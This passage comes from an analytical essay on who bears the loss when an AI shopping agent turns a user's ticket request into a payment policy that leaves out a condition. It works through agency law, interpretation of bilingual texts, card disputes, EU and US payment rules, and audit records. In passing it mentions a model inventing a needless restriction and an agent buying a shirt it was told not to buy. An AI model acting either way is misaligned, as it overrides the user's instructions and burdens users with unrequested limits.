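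A signed mandate would similarly protect the ticket seller. The user approved limits that two back-row seats satisfy, and the seller had no reason to suspect a further condition, so the seller keeps the $640 even if the agent had no actual authority to buy those seats. Software isn't a legal agent, but the seller could get the same result under ordinary contract law by treating the mandate as the user's own statement. The user's words can therefore govern disputes between the user and the provider without binding a merchant to a private conversation.

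The same reasoning applies when a user changes their mind. If the user types "don't buy them after all", a human agent's actual authority ends when the agent has notice of the message. Under section 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized, so a seller that hasn't heard about the change can still rely on the mandate.

The protection doesn't cover a fraudulent reseller that planted its own name in the policy or a seller that knows the limit contains a typing error, because neither has an honest belief to rely on. The belief must also come from the user's conduct, because an agent can't create its own apparent authority just by claiming to have it. If the provider's key signed the mandate, the seller would need to point to something the user did, such as registering a card with the agent.

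## Using both records, with a rule for conflicts

A third position is to keep both records and use each where it is good evidence. If different records can govern different parties, no single record has to govern every dispute.

An auditor compares the agent's action with the compiled policy to check whether enforcement worked, and compares the policy with the user's original instruction to check whether it was compiled faithfully. If the policy and the instruction differ, neither comparison is enough to establish who should pay. The user's approval of the policy helps establish that, because it shows which limits the user had a chance to read and reject.

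Under one possible rule for conflicts, the compiled policy governs for anyone who received only the policy and had no reason to doubt it, usually the seller and the payment companies. The user's original instruction governs between the user and the provider. But if the instruction left a point open and the approval screen plainly settled it, the user is bound by what the screen showed. A card network or a provider would have to write such a rule into its own terms.

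### Four attempted purchases

The concert request and its policy (exactly two tickets, at most $1,000 including fees) show how this would work. The table lists four carts the agent might present and what an auditor would conclude about each from one record alone.

| Cart | Policy | Words | With only the policy and the enforcement log | With only the conversation and the order history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
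| Two front seats, $960 including fees | Allows | Allow | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong |
| Two upper-tier seats, $360, while the $960 pair was on sale | Allows | Exclude | Nothing wrong | A bad purchase, cause unknown |
| Two front seats, $980 plus $44 in fees | Forbids | Allow, if the budget excludes fees | A correct refusal | No tickets, reason unknown |
| Four tickets, $1,400 | Forbids | Exclude | A failed check | A bad purchase, cause unknown |

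The $960 purchase is fine and creates no liability, but it can still hide a fault. The policy's five lines don't mention the stage, so the agent picked the front seats either because its model still had the conversation or by luck. An auditor who reviews only complaints, or only purchases, will never examine this policy, but comparing it with the original instruction allows an auditor to report the missing line before it costs anyone money.

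With the $360 seats, enforcement worked but compilation failed. The agent also chose badly, since it could have consulted the conversation and bought the better pair. Both faults are on the provider's side, so the provider is probably responsible. The seller supplied what the mandate allowed. The user's approval gives the provider only a weak defence, because none of the limits on the screen covered seat location.

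This complaint depends on the $960 pair still having been available, which neither record shows. The seller's signed cart lists only what the agent bought. Somebody would need the seller's inventory or the agent's log of its search results to show that the original instruction ruled out this purchase. The loss is also hard to value, because the user got two valid tickets and spent $600 less than the better pair would have cost. Before the concert, the provider could take the tickets back and reimburse the $360. Afterwards, somebody would have to decide how much compensation the user should get for the poor view.

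The third cart comes to $1,024, and the monitor refuses it. An auditor with both records should report that enforcement worked and that the compiler settled an open question strictly, which is a choice worth noting but hardly an error. The approval matters more here than it did for the upper-tier seats. The screen displayed "including fees", the user accepted it, and the user therefore probably bears the disappointment. If the screen had displayed only "$1,000", the provider would have more to explain. (A well-designed agent would try to reach the user and ask about the extra $24.)

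Suppose instead that a bug let the $1,024 purchase through and the user was happy with it. There would be no dispute, but an auditor should still report the bug, because the next purchase it lets through may be unwanted.

If the agent bought four tickets for $1,400, at least two checks failed. Under AP2 v0.2, the wallet provider checks the amount and the seller checks the quantity, so they are likely responsible. The seller can't defend itself by saying it relied on the mandate, because the mandate said "exactly 2".

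An auditor with only the policy would catch this breach but could miss a later message from the user, such as "make it four, my parents are coming, and I'll go up to $1,400". That message would mean the user wanted the purchase and the policy was out of date. An auditor with only the conversation could not tell whether the model had compiled the request into a policy allowing four tickets and $1,400 or the checks had ignored a correct policy. Engineers would fix those faults in different places, and different companies would pay.

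### A contract in language and code

Lawyers have dealt with paired texts before, and a few of their methods apply here. The example closest in subject is the Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts Advice to Government* (2021), on how the law of England and Wales should treat contracts that rely partly on software. Arya, in *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts*, describes three forms of these contracts: the parties may write the contract in ordinary language and have code carry it out, write it entirely in code, or put some terms in each.

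When a term is written in code, the Law Commission would have a court ask what a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who knows the programming language, would think the code appeared to instruct the computer to do. The Commission rejected the alternative, that code means whatever it does when it runs. In its example, Bob's contract with Alice is a program that pays her 10 ether a week, but after an unforeseen upgrade to the programming language it pays only 5 in week three. Alice would have no complaint under the rejected approach, but under the reasonable-coder test she can argue that the code meant 10.

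The test could rescue some faulty policies. If a developer writes 1000 in a field that counts cents, a coder who saw only that line would read it as $10. A coder who also knew that the mandate was for two concert tickets might conclude that it was meant as $1,000, and the Law Commission insists that context counts. But the test could not add the stage to the five lines. It determines what code means, and no reasonable coder would read these lines as referring to the stage.

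CPB Law's *smart contracts* quotes the view that code has no meaning, only an effect, and that the one real question is whether it fits the ordinary language that came before it or accompanies it. That is a useful way to think about a compiled policy. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Smart legal contracts under English law* takes a similar view of contracts written in ordinary language, where a court would interpret the language and then ask whether the code reflects it. The firm also doubts that the coder test will last, because a coder's first instinct is to run the program, which blurs the line between meaning and effect, and because the test may not work for code that AI systems generate. The worry about AI-generated code seems less serious for five readable lines than for a program nobody can follow.

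*HMRC v Tooth* (2021), which the Law Commission discusses, is closer to the ticket dispute than it first appears. A taxpayer entered an employment loss in a box meant for partnership losses and explained this in a free-text box. The tax authority's computers could read the entry but not the explanation, and the authority argued that each entry should be read on its own. The UK Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a document in English doesn't change its meaning because the recipient chooses to have a machine read it.

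AP2's first version sends the seller a mandate that includes a playback. By the same reasoning, a seller whose software skipped the sentence about seats near the stage could struggle to argue that the sentence didn't count. This extrapolates from a ruling about tax returns, and the court expressly left aside documents in computer language. The reasoning also wouldn't apply under v0.2, where the seller receives no such sentence.

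The Commission advised parties to settle these matters in advance. DLA Piper's *Law Commission's advice on smart legal contracts* (2022) lists the points the Commission wants them to consider, including which text takes precedence in a conflict, who bears the risk of bugs and misunderstandings, and whether the code defines the obligations or only performs them. If the parties don't specify which text takes precedence, a court may have to decide, according to Castle's *Smart Contracts* (2022).

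The distinction between defining and performing is the most helpful for agents, because the answer depends on who is in the dispute. Between the user and the provider, the policy performs an instruction that already exists, but between the user and the seller, the mandate defines the permission, because the seller has nothing else to rely on. A clause that said only "the policy prevails" would treat both disputes the same way.

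The provider would also draft the clause. Castle warns that businesses using coded terms with consumers need to explain them in ordinary language, or risk breaching the transparency and fairness rules in the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015. A clause that let five lines override everything the user had typed would also be a consumer term, and a court might well question whether it was fair.

The comparison fails because the ticket seller was never offered the conversation, whereas both parties to a contract written in natural language and code can see the two texts, or at least could have asked to.

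### Canada's two official versions

Canada's Parliament enacts each statute in English and French, and neither version outranks the other. In *Conférence annuelle Michel-Bastarache*, Thorburn (2026), who sits on Ontario's Court of Appeal, explains that judges handle differences with the *shared-meaning rule*, as the Supreme Court of Canada stated it in *R v Daoust* (2004). A court looks for a meaning that both versions can bear, then checks it against what Parliament was trying to do.

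How the court finds that meaning depends on how the versions differ:

- If one version is ambiguous and the other is clear, the clear one normally settles it. In *R v Mac* (2002), a ban on materials "adapted" for forgery could have meant materials altered for it or merely suitable for it. The French word could only mean suitable, so the court chose that.
- If one version is broader, the narrower one normally wins. A customs tariff applied to "lobster" in English and "homard" in French, which covers only lobsters with claws. Importers of clawless lobsters paid no duty.
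- If both are clear and nothing satisfies both, the court falls back on context and purpose. In *Khosa* (2009), the English text said judges "may" grant a remedy and the French text made it an obligation. The court kept the discretion.

If the ticket request and its policy are read as two versions of one text, the agent had no authority to buy the $360 seats, because the policy allows them but the narrower request does not. It had no authority to buy the $1,024 seats either, because the request is ambiguous about fees and the policy is clear. Only the $960 purchase was authorized. After the user asks for a third ticket for their sister, "exactly 2" and "three" can't both be satisfied, so an adjudicator would turn to purpose, which favours the later message.

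Those results are mostly sensible, but preferring the narrower text also protects every restriction that a model invents. The needless demand for a reason before an airline cancellation would stand, because it is narrower than the airline's own rules. Canadian courts can choose the broader meaning when the narrower one would defeat a provision's purpose. The Supreme Court did so in *BCN*, a 1979 case about a tax deduction. The English text covered property "disposed of", which could include property that was destroyed, while the French word covered only transfers. An adjudicator could reject an invented restriction on the same ground, but would first have to read the conversation to learn the purpose.

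Canadian scholars have criticized the rule for other reasons. Sullivan (2010), in *Some Problems with the Shared Meaning Rule*, objects that it introduces, without satisfactory justification, a new habit of reading statutes strictly. Salembier (2003), in *Rethinking the Interpretation of Bilingual Legislation*, calls the rule largely ineffective. According to Thorburn, Salembier would keep the preference for clear wording over vague wording, presuming that clear wording comes from a clear intention.

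A compiled policy does not support that presumption. Its lines are exact because the format requires it, and they would be just as exact if the user's instruction had been unclear. The part of the Canadian approach that withstands Salembier's criticism is therefore the part that applies least well to compiled policies.

Thorburn explains that the two versions of a law have equal authority because the legislature enacted them both, even where one is a translation of the other. The user may have approved the policy, but nothing equivalent to enactment gives the request and the policy the same rank for everyone concerned.

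The Court of Justice of the European Union can compare a law in up to 24 official languages and follow the majority, which Canadian judges can't do with two. Thorburn cites a survey of 170 judgments from 1960 to 2010 in which the versions diverged. The court resolved 95 by comparing the versions, and in about two-thirds of those it followed the majority. An auditor with only the policy and the user's instruction has no majority to follow. If the playback is added as a third text and agrees with the policy against the instruction, that agreement shouldn't count for much, because the same model probably wrote both.

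Ireland gives the Irish text priority over the English when the two can't be reconciled. Yet Thorburn observes that one Supreme Court judge affirmed this rule, then began the analysis with the English text and mentioned the Irish once. People tend to work from the text they find easier to read. An auditor with ten thousand purchases to check will therefore work from the policy, whatever the contract says about precedence.

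### Treaties and the translator outside the room

Article 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers treaties in several languages. Texts that the parties have authenticated, meaning formally adopted as definitive, are equally authoritative unless the treaty or the parties give one priority. Any other translation counts as authentic only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree. Interpreters must presume that the authentic texts mean the same thing. If ordinary interpretation leaves a difference, they adopt the meaning that "best reconciles the texts", in light of the treaty's object and purpose.

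At first sight, this helps the policy. Crevon and Legum (2022) give the example of a 2007 investment treaty between Mexico and Slovakia. The delegations negotiated in English, and no delegate spoke the other side's language. Translators who had not been in the room produced the Spanish and Slovak texts, yet these rank equally with the English text. Crevon and Legum defend this on the grounds that states, not negotiators, make treaties. Mexico's Senate read and approved the Spanish text, so that text probably best represents what Mexico thought it was accepting.

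A model that compiles a request is like a translator, and the user who approves the result is like the Senate. On that view, the user's approval gives the policy its authority, and the private conversation is not an authentic text because the seller never adopted it.

An adjudicator could still consult the chat log under a rule like Article 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. That article lets a reader use preparatory work, such as negotiating records, to confirm a treaty's meaning, or to determine it when the text is ambiguous or leads to a manifestly absurd result. A $10 limit for two concert tickets is absurd, so the adjudicator would check the chat log and find "$1,000". A policy that permits cheap seats in the upper tier is neither ambiguous nor absurd, so a user who wanted a good view of the stage would lose the dispute.

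The comparison is weakest on approval. A legislature has weeks and a staff to review a treaty in its own language, and it can send the treaty back, while a user approves a policy on a phone screen with a fingerprint. The user also wrote the request that the policy was supposed to carry out, whereas Mexico had no earlier Spanish text of its own that the translator was supposed to reproduce.

Treaty arbitrations also show what can happen when adjudicators can't read one of the texts. Crevon and Legum describe three arbitrations against Turkmenistan over a clause with equally authoritative English and Russian texts. None of the arbitrators read Russian, so they relied on English translations that the parties supplied, and each tribunal had a different one. Two tribunals decided, for different reasons, that investors had to try the local courts first, and the third decided that they didn't. An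 arbitrator who can't read Cedar or Datalog would similarly depend on someone's plain-English account of the policy, and in a dispute with the provider, that account shouldn't come only from the provider.

### Texts of unequal rank

In each of these settings, the law can try to reconcile the texts because somebody with authority adopted both for the same purpose. But the user wrote the instruction, and the compiled policy exists only to carry it out. Treating the two as equals would give a compilation error the same weight as the instruction it misstates. A policy line that contradicts the instruction is better treated as a sign of a mistake, at least in a dispute with the provider.

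An exception applies when the user edits the policy directly. Suppose the user changes the $1,000 limit to $800 on the approval screen. The user wrote that line personally, and after making the request. If the agent then buys seats for $900, the user should be able to rely on the $800 limit, even though the conversation still mentions $1,000. This would be easy to establish if the approval record marked which lines the user edited. If the record contained only the final policy, the edit would look like another compiler error.

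### A protocol that tries to sort disputes

The Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*; Stone, 2026) builds a similar division into software. Stone, of SwarmSync.AI, submitted it to the IETF in April 2026 as an individual draft, which expired on 27 October. It starts from the sound observation that proof of what an agent did isn't proof that the agent did what its principal wanted. It covers only deals between US businesses, so the ticket buyer would have to be a small company treating a client.

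The draft divides disputes into two classes. Code settles *cryptographic* disputes, which include broken signatures, expired tokens, impossible timestamps, and outside data that contradict the agent's record. These must not go to arbitration. Arbitrators settle *semantic* disputes, which include poor quality, lateness, an ambiguous specification, and a delivery that formally complies but doesn't suit the principal's purpose. AI panels hear cases up to $1,000, and people hear larger ones.

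The draft puts `mandate_scope`, a claim that the agent exceeded its mandate, in both the cryptographic and semantic classes. The main list classifies it as cryptographic and describes it as a "deterministic predicate", a test that always gives the same answer. A later table, which translates dispute categories from a companion protocol, places it under disputes about terms, in the semantic class. Software must apply that table whenever a filing uses one of the companion protocol's categories. The same complaint about the same purchase could therefore be barred from arbitration or sent straight to it, depending on its label.

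This may be an editing slip, but the line is hard to draw anyway. Code can decide whether an action fell outside a mandate only after somebody has written the mandate as a test. The four tickets for $1,400 fail the test "exactly 2", so no arbitrator is needed. The $360 seats pass every test, but the buyer's complaint is that the tests are incomplete, which rerunning them can't show.

The buyer therefore has to choose the right label. The complaint would fail at once under `mandate_scope`, but an arbitrator would consider it under `fitness_for_purpose`. The filing fee on a $360 purchase is $36, and a buyer who loses forfeits at least half of it. The draft instructs verifiers to check that the declared class matches the evidence, and it anticipates that adversaries will probe the boundary between the classes. But a verifier with only the mandate can't distinguish a buyer who regrets a purchase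 from one whose instruction is missing from the mandate.

Arbitration wouldn't necessarily recover the principal's original words either. Arbitrators judge semantic disputes against acceptance criteria in the Cart Mandate, which are mostly tests for software to run. The draft requires a tool that compiles the principal's English description into these tests, but the criteria have no field for the description itself. They do allow an entry that requires human review and gives a reason. Someone who noticed that "close to the stage" had no software test could record it there, and a dispute over it would automatically go to arbitration. AP2 v0.2 has no comparable standard entry.

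Stone uses a $250 hotel booking to show what happens without the original instruction. An agent books a room in Portland, Maine, for a principal who wanted Portland, Oregon. The mandate specifies only "Portland" and contains no tests. The principal files a complaint about quality, but the arbitrator rules that the specification was ambiguous. The principal gets $175 back, and the seller keeps $75. The principal also forfeits half of a $25 filing fee, for a total loss of at least $87.50.

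The buyer's evidence in this example is the mandate. If the buyer had told the agent about a meeting in Oregon, the conversation would have shown that the agent caused the ambiguity by leaving the state out of the mandate. But only the two principals are parties to an ADRP dispute, so the buyer and the hotel divide the loss, and the company whose model wrote "Portland" pays nothing.

The draft supports its design with figures too poorly sourced to use for estimating how many agent disputes code could settle. It claims that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online arbitration service, depend on ambiguous specifications, and that companies such as eBay and Upwork can resolve at most 60% to 95% of cases automatically. It cites a home page for Kleros, a general help page for Upwork, and nothing for eBay. The acknowledgements credit the "empirical base-rate floor" to a brainstorming participant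 called Archaeologist.

A better dividing line would depend on what the buyer is disputing. Code can settle a claim that a purchase violated a term of the mandate. If the buyer claims that the mandate omits or misstates one of their instructions, someone has to read the conversation, even when the purchase passed every check.

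## How payment disputes treat an agent that bought the wrong thing

Suppose the user finds that the agent bought two upper-tier seats for $360 while a $960 pair near the stage was still on sale. The seller refuses a refund because it delivered what the agent ordered, so the user calls the bank that issued the card.

The bank can try to reverse the charge through the card network (a *chargeback*). The seller can contest this by sending evidence (*representment*). If neither side gives way, the network decides, though neither it, the bank, nor the seller saw the conversation about the stage.

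### AP2's scenarios for a wrong item

A table in AP2's first version calls an agent's wrong choice a "mispick" and distinguishes mispicks the user approved from those the user didn't. It also includes the case of a user who lies to get a refund.

| Scenario | Key evidence | Does it fit the upper-tier seats? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks blue shoes instead of red, and the user approves the final cart | The Cart Mandate, signed with the user's device key, lists the blue shoes | No, because the user never saw a cart |
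| The agent buys something that violates the signed Intent Mandate, and the user never approved it | The difference between the Intent Mandate and the cart | Only if the mandate mentions the stage |
| The user makes a genuine purchase, then calls it fraudulent | The signed Cart Mandate or Intent Mandate | It may look the same |

A user who approved the blue shoes has little basis for a complaint against the seller. For the tickets, the result depends on the playback. If it included the words "as near the stage as I can get", the user can point to a discrepancy, though someone still has to prove that the $960 tickets were available. If the playback mentioned only two tickets and $1,000, the cart matches the mandate. An honest user's file would then look the same as a dishonest user's, and only the conversation with the agent would show the difference.

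AP2 expects the merchant to send the network the mandates, but the user may not think to send the chat.

AP2's first version would place responsibility on the user, the merchant or the card issuer in the "vast majority of cases". An AI agent would be responsible only if it got a "load bearing decision" wrong, and AP2's example is a fraudster taking over the agent's account. Leaving out the stage also seems like a load-bearing decision. But a chargeback only moves money between the cardholder's and merchant's sides, so making the agent's provider pay would require a separate claim.

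### Checks that pass on the wrong seats

AP2 v0.2 has the adjudicator or its software do the following before relying on the records:

1. Verify the Checkout Mandate under the merchant's rules, which include testing the cart against every constraint on the purchase.
2. Recompute the hash of the cart that the seller signed.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this Checkout Mandate.
4. Verify the Payment Mandate under the payment processor's rules, using the hash of the same cart.
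5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this Payment Mandate.

The upper-tier seats pass all five. That rules out several problems, such as the seller swapping the seats after the sale or the payment belonging to another order, but the user isn't alleging any of them.

If the model had listed only the front blocks as acceptable items, the same seats would fail the first check and the seller would probably lose. The user's request and the view from the seats are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which items the model happened to list.

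The fourth check also has a gap. The processor's rules require only that the payment credential be appropriate for this cart. The rule for checking a payment against the user's limits applies to the wallet provider and the network, and the dispute steps don't mention it. Read literally, the steps recheck the number of tickets but not the budget, though a sensible adjudicator would check both.

These steps establish which records are genuine. AP2 leaves dispute resolution and the retention and retrieval of records out of scope, so the law and the network's rules determine who pays.

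### Debit cards and the meaning of "person"

If the user paid by debit card in the US, the bank applies Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The regulation limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorized transfer, often to $50, and the Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. How much the user can recover therefore depends largely on what counts as "unauthorized."

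Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is unauthorized if a person other than the consumer initiates it without "actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the *access device*, meaning the card, code or other means of reaching the account. That exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized.

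Under the CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives a card to a family member or co-worker is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the authority given, unless the consumer has notified the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. A user who types "don't buy them after all" to the agent has not notified the bank.

It isn't clear that any of this applies to software. The regulation defines a person as a human being or an organization, and its list of organizations doesn't mention programs. If the agent is just a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held under a different statute, then the user initiated the transfer, and a consumer's own transfer can't be unauthorized. If the agent's provider initiated it, the provider is an organization and therefore a person, but the user probably gave it the access device, so the transfer still wouldn't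 count as unauthorized.

A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply under AP2 because the user never gave the agent an access device. The regulation defines an access device as something the *consumer* may use to initiate transfers. Under AP2, the agent pays with a token from the wallet provider, not with the card details, and a token that only the agent can use arguably doesn't qualify. If that argument succeeded, the bank would have to show that the agent had actual authority. That depends on what the user told the agent, so the user's words would matter even in a dispute with the bank.

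The user would still have to meet the "no benefit" requirement, which Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) identifies as a problem for consumers who disown an agent's purchase. Two valid concert tickets are a benefit even if they disappoint the user. The argument is more promising when the purchase is useless, like a non-refundable hotel room in the wrong city.

### Credit cards and "as agreed"

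Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, uses a different test. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by Goodwin, a law firm that advises fintech companies, explains that a charge is authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A signed mandate can create something like apparent authority, so the compiled policy is likely to defeat a claim that the $360 charge was unauthorized.

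Regulation Z also lets credit card holders dispute a charge for goods or services that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Its official comments apply this to deliveries of the wrong item or quantity, but not to complaints about the quality of something the cardholder accepted.

The user would have to say which agreement the seller broke, but the seller agreed to supply two upper-tier concert seats and did so. The user has a stronger argument if the seller received a playback saying that the user wanted to sit near the stage, and a weaker one if the user attended the concert.

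Goodwin expects consumers who simply dislike an agent's choice to describe it as a failure of acceptance or delivery. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, and a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its payment processor. Some merchants may therefore refund $360 rather than contest the dispute.

Because of the two regulations, it matters whether an agent pays by credit or debit card. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that the two types of card give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, and that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. The difference between the cards came up in November 2026 at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a US payments company owned by large banks.

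A business has less protection. Goodwin notes that Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs commercial payment orders. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it.

Goodwin calls the legal position between users and their banks "largely settled", which seems right for an ordinary purchase of usable goods. Some lawyers are less confident about other cases. Financial services lawyers say in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that agents could test the limits of existing consumer protection laws and lead to litigation.

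### Consent and proof in the EU

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, still governs payment disputes. Under Article 64, a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. The payer's bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day.

PSD2 requires more proof from banks. Under Article 72, if a customer denies authorizing a payment, the bank must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded, and not affected by a technical breakdown or other deficiency in the bank's service. A record of the card being used isn't necessarily enough to prove authorization.

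That sounds promising for the ticket buyer, but the consent in question is consent to a *payment*. A signed Payment Mandate allowing up to $1,000 to this seller is good evidence that the user consented to pay it $360. The missing line concerned the seats, and the bank can say that choosing seats was never part of its service. (A bank that ran the shopping agent itself would find this harder to say, and AP2 allows one company to play several roles.)

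Article 76 gives payers a refund for some payments that go through the payee, if the authorization didn't specify an exact amount and the amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. This could help a user whose agent paid an unexpectedly high price, but it wouldn't cover the upper-tier seats, which cost much less than the user expected.

The user also cannot rely on the EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases, because the Consumer Rights Directive excludes leisure services booked for a specific date.

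A new Payment Services Regulation and an accompanying directive will replace PSD2. The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on them on 27 November 2025, but the regulation has a long transition period and doesn't apply yet. The agreed changes include refunds for customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank, but that is a different problem from a customer's own agent misreading a request.

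### An error made with an electronic agent

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, though New York has not, seems at first to cover the ticket dispute. Section 10 applies to changes and errors in electronic records sent between the parties to a transaction. Its official comment gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets but whose own computer system changes the order to 1,000. A shopping agent that drops a condition before the order reaches the seller makes a similar change.

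The remedy for such a change is narrow, though. If the buyer and seller agreed to use a security procedure for detecting changes and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid being bound by the altered record, but only if the other would have caught the change by following the procedure. In the ticket purchase, everybody followed AP2's checks, and the checks couldn't detect the missing stage.

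Section 10 also protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. The individual can avoid the effect of the error if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. To do so, the individual must promptly notify the other side on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't remove this protection by contract.

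This suits someone who types 20 instead of 2 into a seller's chatbot that never asks for confirmation. It fits the ticket buyer poorly because the buyer typed the request correctly and the model made the error. The buyer was also dealing with the provider's agent, not the seller's. And the approval screen offered a chance to correct the policy, at least to a user who could notice what was missing from it.

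Where neither rule applies, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. The user must then ask a court to correct the document, which is difficult when the seller made no mistake.

### The claim against the provider

Because the seller and the bank are largely protected, the user's best claim is against the company whose agent left out the stage. In Goodwin's view, existing statutes don't settle whether that company is liable. Courts decide this case by case under common law, and the result depends on "what the user said, what the agent understood, and what records exist", so an adjudicator would have to look at the user's words.

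Goodwin's own example is harder than the ticket dispute. An agent books a connecting flight that meets all the user's specifications but leaves an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Unlike the ticket buyer, who mentioned the stage, this user never said that the connection had to be possible and would have to argue that this was an implied condition.

Goodwin cites no decided case on a mistranslated instruction. The Perplexity litigation, the most prominent US case on shopping agents, was about access to Amazon's computers. Any prediction about who would win the ticket dispute therefore rests on older law, and few people would sue over $360 to get a ruling.

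According to PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York told the November panel that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. This was one official's view at a conference and doesn't create a rule.

*California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported on 8 December that the state was examining whether major banks unfairly shift liability to customers who let agents use their accounts. If the banks' terms stand, a customer's agreement with the bank could matter more than either the compiled policy or the original instruction.

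### What the card networks ask for

Network rules bind the companies that use the network, although they aren't law. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that let users order through agents to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that reflect the scope of the delegation, and preserve records of the transaction.

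Providers could read the duty to verify the instruction as requiring them to keep either the user's words or the approved limits. TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a newsletter, quotes Visa's rules as requiring "cardholder-defined payment instructions" and says that order confirmations must be kept for 120 days. The quoted phrase could mean either the user's sentence or the five lines compiled from it. According to the newsletter, Visa's and Mastercard's current public guides have no dispute code specifically for agents, so the ticket complaint has to go into a category designed for human shoppers.

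Those categories have their own lists of evidence. According to TinyFish's *The Dispute File Is the Spec*, a merchant defending an online sale under Visa's rules may have to show that it verified the cardholder's identity, that the goods reached a verified address, or that the device and card match an earlier undisputed purchase. Mastercard's guide lists evidence such as signed receipts and authentication records. This evidence helps detect a stranger's use of a stolen card, but the ticket buyer isn't complaining about that.

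Goodwin expects that complying with a network's rules will protect providers from network fines but not from their own customers' claims that an agent exceeded its authority.

American Express has gone further than the evidence lists by promising to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. The ticket buyer might then not have to argue about authorization, if "erroneous" includes a purchase that satisfied every approved limit.

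### Proposals to fill the gap

None of the following proposals would bind the ticket seller today.

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, August 2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a simpler dispute. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. Luitel proposes that the provider preserve the original request and convert it into limits that the user approves and other companies can check.

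Such a chain should make the shirt dispute easy to resolve, because any program can enforce a "no purchase" limit. The ticket dispute would remain, because someone would still have to open the preserved request and compare it with the limits.

Luitel also discusses the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July. The bill would generally require certain agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence that runs across the different companies' systems.

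The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), an open standard, deals with the seller's side of the record. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reported in September that LCP records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and stops high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. In PYMNTS's example, a shopper who asks for a vacation under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it.

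Legal Context Protocol's *Mastercard Agent Pay and Verifiable Intent* explains how LCP would add to Mastercard's format a hash of the merchant's terms and a record that both sides accepted them. Another field could name a dispute process, such as arbitration under the American Arbitration Association's commercial rules, and another would specify where software can file a claim. These additions would be useful because Mastercard's format provides evidence for disputes but no procedure for deciding them.

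LCP could also let users put legal conditions in their signed authorization, such as which terms of service they accept or where a dispute must be heard. This would protect a user who had refused arbitration from an agent that clicked through an arbitration clause, as long as the agent's model had compiled the refusal correctly.

LCP's documentation describes the combined records as "a complete picture". In the ticket dispute, they would show that the authorization was valid, that the agent stayed within it, and that the agent accepted the seller's terms, perhaps including a no-refund clause. A $360 order from a seller the user named probably wouldn't count as high-value or unfamiliar, so it wouldn't have needed a person's approval. The seller would have stronger evidence than before, while the user would still need the chat to show the original instruction.

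## Keeping the source text tied to the policy

The ticket buyer's best claim is against the provider, and it depends on a conversation that neither AP2 nor Mastercard's format requires anyone to keep. Saving the chat would help, but an auditor would still have to work out which message led to which line of the policy, what the user saw before approving it, and which purchase relied on it. That is much easier if the provider's software logs all of this in a single record as it happens.

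### A sample record

In this invented example, the user types the concert request on Monday 7 June, and the agent buys two upper-tier seats when the sale opens on Friday.

```
SOURCE
  received  7 June, 09:14:07 UTC, typed in the phone app
  w1        Buy two tickets for this show
  w2        from this seller
  w3        as soon as they go on sale.
  w4        My budget is $1,000,
  w5        and we want to sit as close to the stage as possible.
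  context   c1: user's earlier message, linking to the 17 July show

COMPILER
  model     ticket-compiler 4.1
  prompt    version 31 (full text saved)

POLICY, version 1
  p1        quantity: exactly 2         from w1
  p2        event: the 17 July show     from w1, c1
  p3        seller: the named seller    from w2, c1
  p4        total: at most $1,000,      from w4
            including fees              added by the model
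  p5        expires: when sale closes   provider's default
  no rule   w3, w5

PLAYBACK    "I'll buy two tickets to the July show, spending up to
            $1,000 in total, as near the stage as I can get."
            shown above p1 to p5 (screen image saved)

APPROVAL    7 June, 09:15:32 UTC, fingerprint, user's device key
            covers playback and policy version 1; no lines edited

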